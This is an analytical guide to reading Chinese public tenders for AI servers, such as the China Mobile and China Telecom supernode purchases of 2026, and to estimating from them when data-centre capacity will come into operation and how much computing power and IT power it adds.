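# Chinese public tenders for AI servers as evidence of when data-centre capacity is built and how large it is

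## Who must publish, where, and what a notice contains

On 16 November 2026 China Telecom, one of China's three big state-owned telecom operators, invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers for no more than 25.788 billion yuan in total, according to *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026), a consultancy note on the Chinese financial site CNFOL. The company posted the invitation on its own procurement website, with bids due in December.

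Outsiders read such notices because no Chinese authority publishes a list of the country's AI data centres with a place, a size and an opening date for each. Public buyers, however, have to put most of their larger purchases out to competition, which means publishing notices that tell suppliers, and anyone else who reads them, what they want. The state newspaper Global Times, commenting on the China Telecom tender, argued that China's AI build-out is "far from opaque" because so many companies publish notices of this kind. That is roughly right for the buyers who have to publish and wrong for the others, so it is important to know which buyers have to publish.

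### Government bodies and universities

The Government Procurement Law, which the Finance Ministry administers, covers ministries, local governments and public institutions such as universities. Whether it applies to a purchase depends on the source of the money and the amount. Under its internal purchasing rules, Southwest Jiaotong University (2024) counts a purchase as government procurement if it uses fiscal funds and is either listed in an official catalogue or above a set value.

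The Finance Ministry's *政府采购信息发布管理办法* (2019), an order in force since March 2020, requires these buyers to publish the tender notice, the award, the contract, and a notice of any purchase from a single supplier without competition. Central bodies post on the ministry's own site, the China Government Procurement Network (中国政府采购网), and local bodies post on its provincial branches. The site must put a notice up within one working day, and if two sites carry different versions, the national one counts. Officials who fail to publish required information face penalties. Secret projects follow separate rules. The Finance Ministry (2017) had earlier described the network as the only national outlet it has designated for government procurement, so researchers can start there.

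Contracts are often the most detailed of these documents. The asset-management office of Harbin Institute of Technology (2024) tells staff to upload each government procurement contract to the national site within two working days of stamping it. Shanghai's procurement portal publishes whole contracts. In *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2026年建设项目的合同*, the Pudong New Area Big Data Center, a district agency, buys cloud services from China Mobile in June 2026 for 50,679,937.92 yuan. The contract includes the names and telephone numbers of contacts on both sides. In *跨学科多模态人工智能计算平台服务器集群（三期）合同书*, ShanghaiTech University buys the third phase of an AI server cluster from China Telecom's Shanghai branch. Carriers therefore appear in the record as sellers as well as buyers, and a search on a carrier's name alone will return both kinds of contract.

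### State-owned companies

State-owned companies matter more than government bodies for AI capacity, partly because they spend far more. CCTV's *2024年全国公共采购向“绿”而行 以“数”为媒构建高质量发展新引擎* puts government procurement in 2024 at about 3.3 trillion yuan and purchases by centrally owned companies at more than 18 trillion. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a draft government plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on AI data centres that the state-owned carriers would mostly operate.

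These companies come under a different law, the Tendering and Bidding Law, and a different authority, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. The NDRC's *必须招标的工程项目规定* (2018) sets out which construction projects need a tender. A project qualifies if money from state companies has the controlling or dominant share, or if government budgets supply at least 2 million yuan and at least 10% of the investment. Within such a project, any contract for important equipment worth 2 million yuan or more must go to tender. AI hardware orders easily reach this threshold, since ten ordinary servers at 200,000 yuan each are enough.

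When a computing centre has several owners, whether the rule covers it can depend on the meaning of "controlling". NDRC (2020) guidance interprets this as holding at least half of the capital, having enough votes to sway the shareholders' decisions, or having actual control through an agreement, and it adds all state contributions together. Three city-owned investors with 20% each would therefore bring a project under the rule, though none of them controls it alone.

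The *招标公告和公示信息发布管理办法*, measures on tender announcements that took effect in 2018, require buyers to publish on the China Tendering and Bidding Public Service Platform (中国招标投标公共服务平台) or a provincial counterpart. Notices are free to read, and the platforms must keep them traceable for at least ten years. Buyers may withhold state secrets and commercial secrets.

The same measures set the minimum contents of each notice. The candidate notice, which lists the expected winners before the award is final, must give their ranking, bid prices and delivery times. The award notice that follows need only name the winner, so a researcher who skips the candidate notice may never see a price.

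It is less clear how far the must-tender rule covers the carriers' biggest server purchases, because the rule concerns equipment for construction projects and a national server order need not belong to any one project. Centrally owned companies also have other purchasing instructions, including a 2024 guideline from the state-assets regulator and the NDRC, reported in *SOE purchase reform set to spur SMEs* (Zhong, 2024). In practice the carriers publish procurement notices, China Telecom on its Sunshine Procurement site (阳光采购网) and China Mobile and China Unicom on procurement sites of their own. For example, the news feed GMT8 Press republished a list of candidates for network equipment from China Mobile's site in *Preliminary information on the pre-winning bid for the centralized procurement project* (2025).

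Wei (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *人大常委会丨我国拟修法完善招标投标领域监管措施防治腐败*, that legislators took up a draft revision of the tendering law in June 2026. Under the draft, buyers who must hold tenders would also publish their tender plans in advance and their main reasons for choosing a winner. The plans would give outsiders an earlier sign of new capacity than they have now.

### The armed forces and private firms

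The Government Procurement Law leaves military purchasing to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA still publishes many of its unclassified tenders and awards, chiefly on the Military Procurement Network (军队采购网). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a contract value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and covered drones, logistics systems and virtual-reality equipment as well as computing. The data exclude classified documents, and McFaul, Bresnick and Chou expect actual military AI purchasing to be larger.

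Purchases by private firms are the main gap in the tender record. The NDRC's 2018 rule covers projects that use state money and a short list of large public infrastructure, so firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba can generally buy servers for their own use without publishing anything. The Global Times article cites the China Telecom tender against the claim that Chinese AI depends on smuggled American chips, but a state carrier's order is not evidence of what private companies have bought.

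### One notice, field by field

Most notices are for small, routine purchases. In 2026, for example, Beijing's sports bureau set out its requirements for four servers in a short document, *2026购置专用设备（服务器）采购需求*. This was not an AI purchase, but AI purchases use the same format.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 798,000 yuan, also the price ceiling | At most about 200,000 yuan a server |
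| Quantity | 4 | The size of the order, once the type of server is clear |
| Payment | 50% + 50% | Little, as neither half has a date |
| Delivery | Within 15 days of signing | The date by which the hardware should arrive |
| Place | The buyer's machine room | Who will house it, without an address |
| Processors | Two per server, 7-nanometre, ARM design, at least 32 cores at 2.6 GHz | Probably Huawei's Kunpeng 920 |
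| Storage | Twelve hard disks of at least 10 terabytes | A machine for keeping files |
| Operating systems | Three Chinese ones | A preference for domestic technology |
| Power supplies | Two of at least 2,000 watts, one as a spare | A draw of roughly 2 kilowatts at most |

The processor row shows that a specification can indicate the intended product without naming a brand. China's procurement regulations treat a demand for one brand as unfair to other bidders, so buyers describe the product they want in enough detail that few others fit. The technical requirements are therefore often the best guide to whose chips a buyer wants. This list has no accelerator card, the part that does the heavy arithmetic in AI, so the purchase doesn't count as AI capacity, whatever its title.

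The sports bureau's document leaves out some standard fields because the bureau meant to order from the city's electronic marketplace for government buyers. For an open tender, the city of Xinyang's rules for procurement agents, the *信阳市政府采购代理机构监督备案使用培训管理办法*, also call for the buyer's name and address, the qualifications bidders need, the deadline, when and where the buyer will open the bids, and a contact person.

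An award notice can also give prices for individual items. The United Daily News article *拒絕進口！華為數據備份設備 進廣東中移動採購大單* describes a notice on the Finance Ministry's site for a computing platform in Shenzhen. China Mobile's Guangdong company won with a bid of 150 million yuan, including 44.598 million for a single Huawei storage system. The buyer refused imported products for all the core equipment.

The quantity field is the most likely to mislead. Xi'an Jiaotong University sought an AI cluster with a price ceiling of 27 million yuan and gave the quantity as "1 batch". In such cases, any count of servers and chips is in the technical annex, which a reader has to find separately.

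### The hardware and its units

An accelerator card is a chip module such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. An AI server is a computer built around such cards, often eight of them, with a pair of ordinary processors to manage the work. Huawei makes both accelerators (Ascend) and ordinary processors (Kunpeng), which causes confusion. United Daily News, in *華為鯤鵬奪伺服器大單*, reported that China Telecom had ordered 40,000 servers for nearly 11.5 billion yuan, about 70% of it from companies that build on Kunpeng. At under 290,000 yuan a server, that order adds general computing capacity and almost no AI capacity.

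A supernode joins many AI servers by very fast links so that their cards work as one large machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend chips, equivalent to 48 servers of eight chips each. The links matter most for training, which sets a model's parameters by running it over enormous amounts of data, because thousands of cards must keep exchanging results. Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, can run on smaller groups of cards, and operators can spread it over many sites.

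Chinese bodies usually state AI capacity in EFLOPS at FP16. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, FP16 means that each number is stored in 16 bits, and a PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS. An H100 has a peak of just under 1 PFLOPS at FP16, so 1 EFLOPS is about a thousand H100s. Guangxi Guoli Tendering's *广西壮族自治区信息中心智能算力服务采购（GXZC2026-G3-001027-GLZB）公开招标文件预公示内容* (2026) specifies at least 354 PFLOPS for a regional government cloud, at a ceiling of 41.94 million yuan. China Broadnet, the state cable operator, recently offered about 720 million yuan for at least 435 PFLOPS, according to CNFOL. That is about 17 times the price for a quarter more computing power, probably because Guangxi is paying for a service while China Broadnet is buying equipment. Price is therefore a poor measure of capacity unless one knows whether a notice is for a service or for equipment.

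The number format behind a capacity figure matters nearly as much. CNFOL puts China Telecom's own AI capacity in mid-2026 at 118.8 EFLOPS but doesn't give the format. That would equal about 120,000 H100s if the figure is for FP16, or about 60,000 if it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 runs twice as fast.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They add up the peak 8-bit speed of all the cards and divide by that of one H100, about 2 PFLOPS. A thousand cards half as fast as an H100 count as 500. The measure ignores memory and the links between cards, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

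IT power is the electricity that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling. An eight-card H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, five times the limit for the sports bureau's machines, so a megawatt can power roughly 100 such servers, or 800 cards. China Telecom's chairman said on 4 December 2026 that the company has 16 campuses of the hundred-megawatt class (ITHome, *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设*). A hundred megawatts of IT power could power about 80,000 H100s, but these campuses also hold ordinary servers, and the rating may include cooling.

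CUDA is the software platform that programs use to run on Nvidia's accelerators, and CANN is the equivalent for Huawei's. Either name in a technical requirement points to the chip's maker, even if the buyer mentions no model. CANN is close to conclusive, since Huawei built it for its Ascend chips. A minimum number of "CUDA cores" fits only Nvidia's products, but a buyer who asks for "CUDA compatibility" may end up with a Chinese card, because some Chinese chipmakers offer tools for moving CUDA programs to their own hardware.

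## What each notice dates

A Chinese public purchase of AI servers goes through about ten steps between the first approval and the operational date, when the installed servers start doing useful work. Most of the notices that buyers publish come from the first five or six steps, so outsiders have to estimate the operational date from documents published months, sometimes more than a year, earlier.

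### From approval to award

The first step depends on the buyer. A state-owned company approves a new data centre internally, and outsiders usually learn of the approval when the company looks for a builder. China Mobile (2026) invited contractors to prequalify for *中国移动京津冀（北京）国际信息港6号地数据中心项目*, a pair of data-centre buildings and a pair of power buildings in northern Beijing. The notice cites two approvals, numbered 2 and 4 of 2026, and a planned construction time of 691 calendar days. The approval numbers show that the company committed to the project in 2026. They only suggest when servers will run there, but even if construction had started on 1 January 2026, it would have lasted until late November 2027, so operation before 2028 is very unlikely.

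Government bodies publish a purchase intention (采购意向), a few lines giving the project's name, an outline, a budget and the expected month of purchase. Under a 2020 Finance Ministry notice, they should in principle do this at least 30 days before the purchase begins. The buyer can still change or drop the plan. Some buyers also publish draft tender documents. Guangxi Guoli Tendering's draft for the regional government cloud gave the computing power and price ceiling but left the month, day and hour of the bid deadline blank, so outsiders could learn the size of the purchase but almost nothing about its timing.

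The tender notice is the first document with a firm date. By then the buyer has a budget and a specification and has decided to take bids. The notice also sets the bid deadline, but that date can still move until it passes, because a buyer who changes the tender documents late has to postpone it.

The candidate notice names the likely winners. It isn't yet an award, though the Chinese financial press often reports it as one. In June 2026 the Securities Times, in *超16亿元 烽火通信旗下长江计算中标中国电信高性能服务器集中采购项目*, reported that Changjiang Computing had won more than 1.6 billion yuan of server orders from China Telecom, with a 20% share of one lot, when the company had only been listed as a candidate. The resulting date is usually wrong by only a few days, but losing bidders can object during those days.

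The award notice identifies the winner. If the winner is a listed company, its own filing may give a more exact date for the award and the value of the company's share.

### The legal intervals

China's two procurement laws and their implementing rules set minimum or maximum times for some of these steps.

| Interval | Government Procurement Law and its rules | Tendering and Bidding Law and its rules |
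|---|---|---|
| Early warning to start of purchase | At least 30 days, in principle | None |
| Issue of tender documents to bid deadline | At least 20 days | At least 20 days |
| Late change that affects bids, to bid deadline | At least 15 days | At least 15 days |
| End of evaluation to choice of winner | Evaluation report to the buyer within 2 working days, choice within 5 more | Candidate notice within 3 days of the report, online for at least 3 days |
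| Choice of winner to award notice | Within 2 working days | No general limit |
| Award letter to contract | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Contract to its publication | Within 2 working days | No duty to publish |
| Contract to delivery, acceptance and operation | Set by the contract | Set by the contract |

The 20-day minimum and the candidate notice in the right-hand column apply to projects that must go to tender, which may not include all of the carriers' national orders. The carriers' timing is still compatible with the rule. Under it, going from notice to award takes at least a little over three weeks, with 20 days for bids, about a day for evaluation and three days for the candidate notice. China Mobile's big autumn tender for supernodes took 29 days just to reach the candidate stage.

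Nearly all the legal time limits apply to paperwork. Under them, a tender notice published on the first of a month can't lead to a contract before about the 25th, and a contract should follow an award letter within 30 days. Neither law limits how long a buyer can wait for its servers or take to switch them on.

Both laws are under revision. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, gave each draft a first reading in June 2026, and public comments were due by 25 July (Djaghe, *China's legislature takes up revisions of government procurement laws*, 2026). The draft Government Procurement Law would move the whole process online (China Daily, *Draft law targets greater transparency in government procurement system*, 2026). Wei reported that the draft Tendering and Bidding Law would promote electronic tendering. Its advance tender plans would fill the empty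 box in the first row of the table. The committee passed neither draft on 28 August (HK01, *十四屆全國人大常委會第二十四次會議閉幕*, 2026), and neither appears to have passed since. The intervals in the table should therefore still hold, but anyone dating a purchase from 2027 will need to check them again.

### From contract to operation

A contract sets the date when the supplier's obligations begin and often a delivery deadline. Beijing's 2026 tender document for expanding its government cloud, *北京市政务云算扩容项目智能算力购置部分*, sets unusually clear deadlines. The city wanted 20 servers with graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator, and one switch, for at most 27.46 million yuan. The supplier has one month from signing to deliver the hardware and three months from signing to finish installing and commissioning it. The signing date therefore implies that the equipment will be operational within about three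 months, if the supplier keeps to the terms.

In this purchase of only 20 machines, a server could arrive up to two months before it does any useful work. Delivery dates are easy to mistake for operational dates, which for a small city project means an error of weeks.

Some contracts also define what counts as finished. Under the Pudong contract for cloud services, China Mobile's Shanghai company hands over only after installation, commissioning, a trial run and acceptance by the buyer. The one-year service period starts when the company delivers each service, which it must prove with test records. Acceptance is therefore the best stand-in for the operational date in the procurement process. However, the rules under the Government Procurement Law require buyers to publish acceptance results only for services to the general public, so most buyers of AI servers publish nothing at this stage.

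Even acceptance can come before real use, since a new cluster may not have customers yet. If the operational date becomes public at all, it is usually through a company announcement or a local newspaper.

### Why a centralised tender is not yet an order

Telecom carriers' notices are harder to date because the carriers buy in two stages. In a centralised tender, the head office invites bids once for the whole company and fixes the suppliers, their prices and each supplier's share of the business. Provincial companies and other branches then place the actual orders in batches, as their own projects need equipment. In legal terms the centralised tender sets up a framework, and the quantity in its notice is the head office's estimate of how much the branches will order.

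The carriers describe the quantities in their tenders as estimates. According to the website of Shenzhou Kuntai, a server maker, China Telecom "estimated" 156,000 servers for its 2024–2025 tender. China Mobile used the same word for 640 sets of AI storage equipment in October 2026, with a ceiling of 2.335 billion yuan before tax (C114, *23.35亿元！中国移动智算存储集采，规模为640套*, 2026). Ge Haoyue's article in the financial magazine Caixin, *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采* (2026), describes the carriers' multi-year tenders as a way to line up equipment for data centres they will build later.

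An estimate can be too low as well as too high. In April 2026 China Mobile bought 6,208 AI cards in supernodes for 2.06 billion yuan. By late July it had issued a "supplementary" tender for about 3,840 more, described in C114's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026). An estimate that treated the April purchase as China Mobile's need for the year would have been more than a third too low by August.

The July tender also shows how the shares work. China Mobile split it into two lots. If the first lot had two winners, the higher-ranked was to get 1,920 cards (71.43%) and the other 768 (28.57%). A sole winner would get the whole lot. In a framework tender, these percentages matter more than the card counts. If the branches order only half of the estimate, each supplier can normally expect half as many cards, and this breaches no commitment.

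When a lot is split into shares, a winner's bid can also overstate the value of its award. Shenzhou Kuntai's parent company bid 5.93 billion yuan for one lot of the 2024–2025 tender and was listed for an 11% share. The bid almost certainly covers the entire lot, so the company's expected business was about 650 million yuan. If the bid covered only the 11% share, the whole lot would have been worth about 54 billion yuan, or almost 350,000 yuan per server even if it had included all 156,000 servers in the tender.

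It isn't always clear from a notice whether it is for a framework or a firm purchase. The July notice was for both, since its title combines equipment for the 2026 expansion of China Mobile's AI centre in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, with the supplementary national purchase for 2026–2027. Kuai Keji's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) reports that all 3,840 cards are going to Hohhot. That may be right, but going by the notice's title, one of the two lots could have been for Hohhot and the other for branches elsewhere.

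A span of years in the title, the word 预估 (estimated), a percentage split between suppliers and the lack of a delivery address all suggest a framework agreement. A named building and a fixed delivery period that starts when the contract is signed suggest a firm purchase, which an outsider can date much more precisely.

### China Mobile's first tender for new-generation supernodes

China Mobile's purchase of "new-generation" AI supernodes for 2026–2027 is the best recent example for working through the dates. The company opened the tender on 29 September 2026 with a notice for 20,480 cards, 448 switches to connect the machines and 82 storage units. Zhidongxi's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) gives the sequence of events that followed.

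On 28 October China Mobile named five candidate suppliers. Huakun Zhenyu would supply 6,144 cards (30%), PowerLeader (宝德计算机) 5,120 (25%), Huaqi Zhihui 4,096 (20%), Baixin 3,072 (15%) and Shenzhou Kuntai 2,048 (10%). The delivery term was 30 days and the total was between 11.6 and 11.7 billion yuan.

On Monday 2 November, the surveillance-camera maker Dahua told the stock exchange that its subsidiary Huaqi Zhihui had won about 2.63 billion yuan of the business. The sale is a related-party transaction because China Mobile owns more than 5% of Dahua. The filing date fits the rules, because the three-day minimum for the candidate notice ended on Saturday 31 October.

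The amount in the filing probably includes China's 13% value-added tax, while the total excludes it. A 20% share of 11.65 billion is 2.33 billion, and adding the tax gives 2.63 billion. Reports of the Hohhot tender differ in the same way. Kuai Keji put Changjiang Computing's share at about 621 million yuan before tax, which is about 702 million with tax, and a Securities Times headline put it at over 700 million.

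The operational date is not on record, and estimating it takes several assumptions. The table estimates it for three cases: the first cards if everything goes as fast as it reasonably can, the full quantity if the tender is one firm order, and the last cards if the branches order under the framework until it ends.

| Step | First cards, fastest | One firm order | Last cards, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
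| Award | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Contract | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Order | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| Delivery | 2 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 30 January 2028 |
| Operation | Mid-December 2026 | Early March 2027 | End of March 2028 |

All three cases treat the date of Dahua's filing as the date of the award. The fastest case assumes that China Mobile signs and orders on the same day, and the other two assume that signing takes the full 30 days the law allows. The first column is therefore a test of what is possible, and hardly a forecast.

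All three also start the 30-day delivery term at the order. If the term starts at the contract instead, the firm-order column doesn't change, because its contract and order coincide, but the slowest case would then match it. A supplier with machines in stock could deliver in under 30 days, so delivery could come before mid-December.

The fastest case allows two weeks for installation and testing, a guess at how quickly a practised team could set up a single supernode in a hall that already has power and cooling. The other cases use the two-month figure from Beijing's cloud purchase. That was a much smaller job, but a carrier has more staff and does this work more often.

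The slowest case assumes that "2026–2027" in the title lets branches order until the last day of 2027. If China Mobile extends the framework, as a buyer might when chips are scarce, the last cards would arrive even later.

More than a year separates the firm order from the slowest framework order, so the kind of tender affects the date far more than any of the legal intervals. The matching switches and storage, in quantities that aren't round, such as 448 and 82, look like the parts list for particular clusters that China Mobile had already designed, which suggests a firm order. But the tender's two-year title and percentage split are typical of a framework.

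The most likely answer lies between the two. On 20 November, only 18 days after Dahua's filing, China Mobile opened a second batch two and a half times as large as the first. It would have had little reason to hurry if it meant to leave most of the first batch unordered until late 2027. If the branches order most of the first batch by the end of March 2027, the cards would be delivered by the end of April and running by about the end of June. The first half of 2027 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for most of the 20,480 cards. The main objection is that a buyer who expects a shortage may reserve chips long before it has rooms for them. In that case, the quick second tender would reflect worry about supply and be weak evidence of when the first batch will run.

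### What makes dates slip

These estimates suppose that nothing goes wrong. Delays mostly push dates later, and a few of them leave a public trace.

The delay from a failed tender is the easiest to see. Both laws call for at least three bidders, and a buyer who attracts fewer must normally issue a new notice, which restarts the 20-day minimum. A price ceiling can also make a tender fail, since buyers reject any bid above it. The ceiling is more likely to be too low if hardware prices rise between when the budget is drafted and the bid deadline. If China Mobile had needed to repeat its autumn tender, the delay would probably have been about a month, based on the first round.

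Objections from losing bidders delay a carrier's tender less than a government one. In a carrier's tender, under the Tendering and Bidding Law's rules, a bidder must object while the candidate notice is posted, and the buyer must reply within three days and pause the tender until it does. In a government tender, a supplier has seven working days to query the result, and the buyer has seven working days to answer. The finance authorities can then take another 30 working days to decide a formal complaint, and can suspend the purchase for up to 30 days in the meantime.

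Acceptance tests can cause delays after delivery, because a supernode has many parts that must all work together. Zhang Dixuan, who heads Huawei's Ascend computing business, said on 2 November 2026 that its newest supernode joins 1,024 AI chips with more than 1,300 interconnect chips and over 4,000 optical modules, according to the United Daily News article *AI算力戰從晶片走向系統 阿里、華為等巨頭拚超節點* (2026). An Alibaba Cloud employee told the same newspaper that his company's design removes the cables between chips partly to reduce faults and make repairs easier, so makers evidently regard the links as a weak point. Buyers rarely publish test results, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a purchase passed its first test.

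Unfinished buildings are another cause. China Mobile had candidate suppliers for the Hohhot cards by 26 August 2026, but the builder finished two new data-centre buildings there, with 120 megawatts of IT power, only shortly before 12 October, according to ITHome's *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容工程* (2026). If the cards were meant for those buildings, quick delivery would have brought them to a building site. ITHome's figure for the site's enlarged computing capacity applied only once the buildings entered service, so they were finished but not yet operating in October. A carrier can save months by tendering for equipment during construction if the builder is on time, but the server notice then can't date the capacity, because that depends on when the building is ready.

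### Chip supply

Chip shortage is probably the largest risk to the dates of the current tenders, and the hardest to observe, because the carriers' notices cover only the purchase of servers, and the server makers then order the chips. For example, The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders* reports that the chip designer Kunlunxin announced orders from server makers such as H3C and ZTE, which were supplying China Mobile. Whether a server maker can meet a 30-day delivery term therefore depends on its place in the chip maker's queue.

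The chip maker in China Mobile's autumn tender is very probably Huawei. Kuai Keji describes the Hohhot machines as Ascend supernodes, and two of their suppliers, Huakun Zhenyu and PowerLeader, are also the two largest winners of the autumn tender. Shenzhou Kuntai builds AI servers with Ascend chips too. Huawei's new Ascend 950 supernode has 1,024 chips, and each of the five shares is a whole multiple of that number. The total of 20,480 cards would fill exactly 20 of these supernodes, but it isn't a multiple of the 384 chips in Huawei's older CloudMatrix 384. The card numbers would also fit some other machines, such as Alibaba's 128-chip model, but together with the suppliers they make the Ascend 950 the likely choice.

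Huawei's 950 chip comes in two versions that share the same processor but use different memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, wrote in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The 950DT, which has faster memory, was due in the fourth. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei. This is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly, and Chinese companies make it only in small amounts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei avoided the problem in the 950PR by using a slower, more available type of memory, and kept the scarce type for the 950DT.

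If China Mobile has ordered the 950PR, a 30-day term is plausible. If it has ordered the 950DT, the earliest deliveries would fall in the first months of that chip's production, when any delay at Huawei would also delay deliveries to the buyer. The 950DT is somewhat more likely, because Huawei presents the 950 supernode as suitable for training as well as inference, and training needs fast memory.

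Huawei has said little publicly about timing. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, records that the company published a roadmap on 18 September 2025 with both versions of the 950 planned for 2026. Zhang Aijun, a marketing head in Huawei's computing division, put deliveries of the CloudMatrix 384 at 550 by early 2026, according to the United Daily News, and Zhang Dixuan, another Huawei manager, put the number of Ascend supernodes in use at over 1,000 in November. The second figure may include machines of other sizes, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of the pace. Neither man is reported as giving a quantity or shipping date for the 950.

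Outside estimates of output differ widely. Epoch AI's median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, made up of about 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 older 910Cs. McGuire's median, from December 2025, was 1 million, only half of them 950s, with 2 million as an aggressive case. I give Epoch AI's figures more weight because it had later information, including a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR. But its 950DT estimate is the least certain of the three because it depends on guesses about smuggled memory and the output of Chinese memory makers.

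The autumn tender's 20,480 cards equal only about 3% of the estimated 950PR output for 2026, or 6% of the 950DT output. With the second batch of 52,160, China Mobile alone would need the equivalent of 23% of a year's 950DT production, and China Telecom and the private internet companies also buy Ascend chips. China Mobile can probably get its first 20 supernodes close to schedule if Huawei gives a state carrier priority. Otherwise, a one-quarter delay in 950DT production would move the central estimate for the first batch from the first half of 2027 to the third quarter.

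## Turning a tender into chips, computing power and megawatts

Buyers order servers or cards, but analysts compare data centres by their H100-equivalents and IT power. Five short formulas connect the two:

- Cards = servers × cards per server.
- H100-equivalents = cards × the peak 8-bit speed of one card ÷ 1.98 PFLOPS, the peak 8-bit speed of an H100.
- EFLOPS = cards × the peak speed of one card in PFLOPS ÷ 1,000.
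- IT power in megawatts = cards × kilowatts per card ÷ 1,000, where the kilowatts include the card's share of the server, network and storage.
- Price per card = total price ÷ cards.

The price per card can help catch mistakes in the estimate of size, though it adds nothing to the estimate itself. If an analyst accidentally doubles the number of cards, the calculated price per card halves and usually looks too low compared with other purchases.

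China Telecom's supernode tender of 16 November 2026 is a good test of the method because press accounts omit both the number of cards and the chip. CNFOL has the fullest account of the terms. China Telecom expects to buy 5,248 servers, 110 high-performance storage units and 374 switches, along with integration, tuning and testing, for at most 25.788 billion yuan including tax. The contract is valid until 31 December 2027, and suppliers deliver in batches to several places as orders come in. Bids are due at 10 a.m. on 7 December 2026.

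The servers come in two configurations, one for clusters of up to 1,024 cards and the other for clusters of up to 256. Both need liquid cooling and an 800-gigabit network. Only manufacturers may bid, without partners or agents. China Telecom will accept a winner's machines only after they pass a performance test as a working cluster.

### From servers to cards

AI servers usually hold eight cards. ITHome's *新华三发布 UniPoD S81000 X1 超节点，单域支持 40 张国产 GPU*, on a new machine from the Chinese server maker H3C, treats eight as the conventional design. The 3,840 cards that China Mobile bought in August 2026 came in 480 compute nodes, also eight to a node, according to Kuai Keji. China Telecom's 5,248 servers fit this pattern, because at eight cards each they would make exactly 41 clusters of 1,024 cards, or 41,984 cards in total.

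The servers very probably hold eight cards each. Sixteen would also divide evenly, into 82 clusters, but the price fits eight better. The ceiling works out to about 614,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) a card at eight cards a server, 307,000 at sixteen and 1.23 million at four. China Mobile's bids in October came to about 570,000 yuan a card, which is close only to the eight-card figure. The sixteen-card price would suit an older chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Huawei puts eight of those in a server too.

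The figure of 41 clusters is less certain, because China Telecom could split the servers between the two configurations in many ways. For example, 5,248 servers would also make 164 clusters of 256 cards. The split doesn't change the total number of cards, as long as both configurations have eight cards a server.

The formula does not work for servers without accelerator cards, such as the 40,000 ordinary servers China Telecom ordered in June 2026. Liu (2026), in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance*, valued that order at $1.7 billion. Treating these servers as eight-card AI servers would give 320,000 cards, nearly eight times as many as in the November tender. The price check reveals the mistake, because the ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan would allow only about 36,000 yuan a card. At the ceiling prices, a server in the November tender costs about 4.9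 million yuan, 17 times as much as one in the June tender.

A tender that mixes server types is harder to convert into chips. The server maker Shenzhou Kuntai qualified for two lots of China Telecom's 2024–2025 tender for 156,000 servers with a general-purpose server, a storage server, and AI servers for inference and for training. Multiplying all 156,000 servers by eight chips each would overstate the chip count, and dividing the total price by 156,000 would not give the price of an AI server. The lots have to be separated first, and if a single lot mixes types, only the technical annex or the unit prices can be used to tell them apart.

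### Which chip

The tender's label, "N series" (N系列), is weak evidence about the chips. The N could stand for NPU (Huawei's term for its accelerators), Nvidia, or neither. China Telecom's June tender had a "G series" of servers with ARM and C86 processors, all of them Chinese-made, according to United Daily News. The G may therefore abbreviate *guochan* (国产, "domestically made"). That might suggest the N series is not Chinese-made, but this is a guess based on one letter.

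The specification is more useful, because its larger configuration exactly matches the maximum size of Huawei's Ascend 950 supernode. United Daily News's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026) reports that the supernode, first shown as a working machine at a Shanghai conference in 2026, is made of 64-card cabinets and links up to 1,024 cards. The older CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C, doesn't match, since neither 1,024 nor 41,984 is a multiple of 384. The Ascend 950 supernode was also on sale by the time of the tender. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that it had entered large-scale commercial use.

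But other companies besides Huawei make supernodes of this size. H3C's range runs from 32 to 1,024 cards, according to the Securities Times, and H3C builds with other companies' chips. For the smaller configuration, Baidu has a 256-card supernode based on its Kunlun P800 chip. United Daily News reported in May 2026 that the supernode was due to go on sale that June. China Telecom could therefore end up with a different make of chip in each configuration.

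The servers are very unlikely to use Nvidia chips, since US export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China and a state company would have to buy 42,000 of them in a public tender. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said on 4 December that the company stands by using Chinese chips to train Chinese models. It has six Chinese-chip clusters of the ten-thousand-card class and used 910C supernodes to train its latest model, ITHome reports. The *GT Voice* column in Global Times presents the tender as a test of Chinese chips. It cites Moore Threads' MTT S5000, 2,000 of which run at a computing centre in Wuxi, as a Chinese chip already in use, but does not say which chips the tender will bring.

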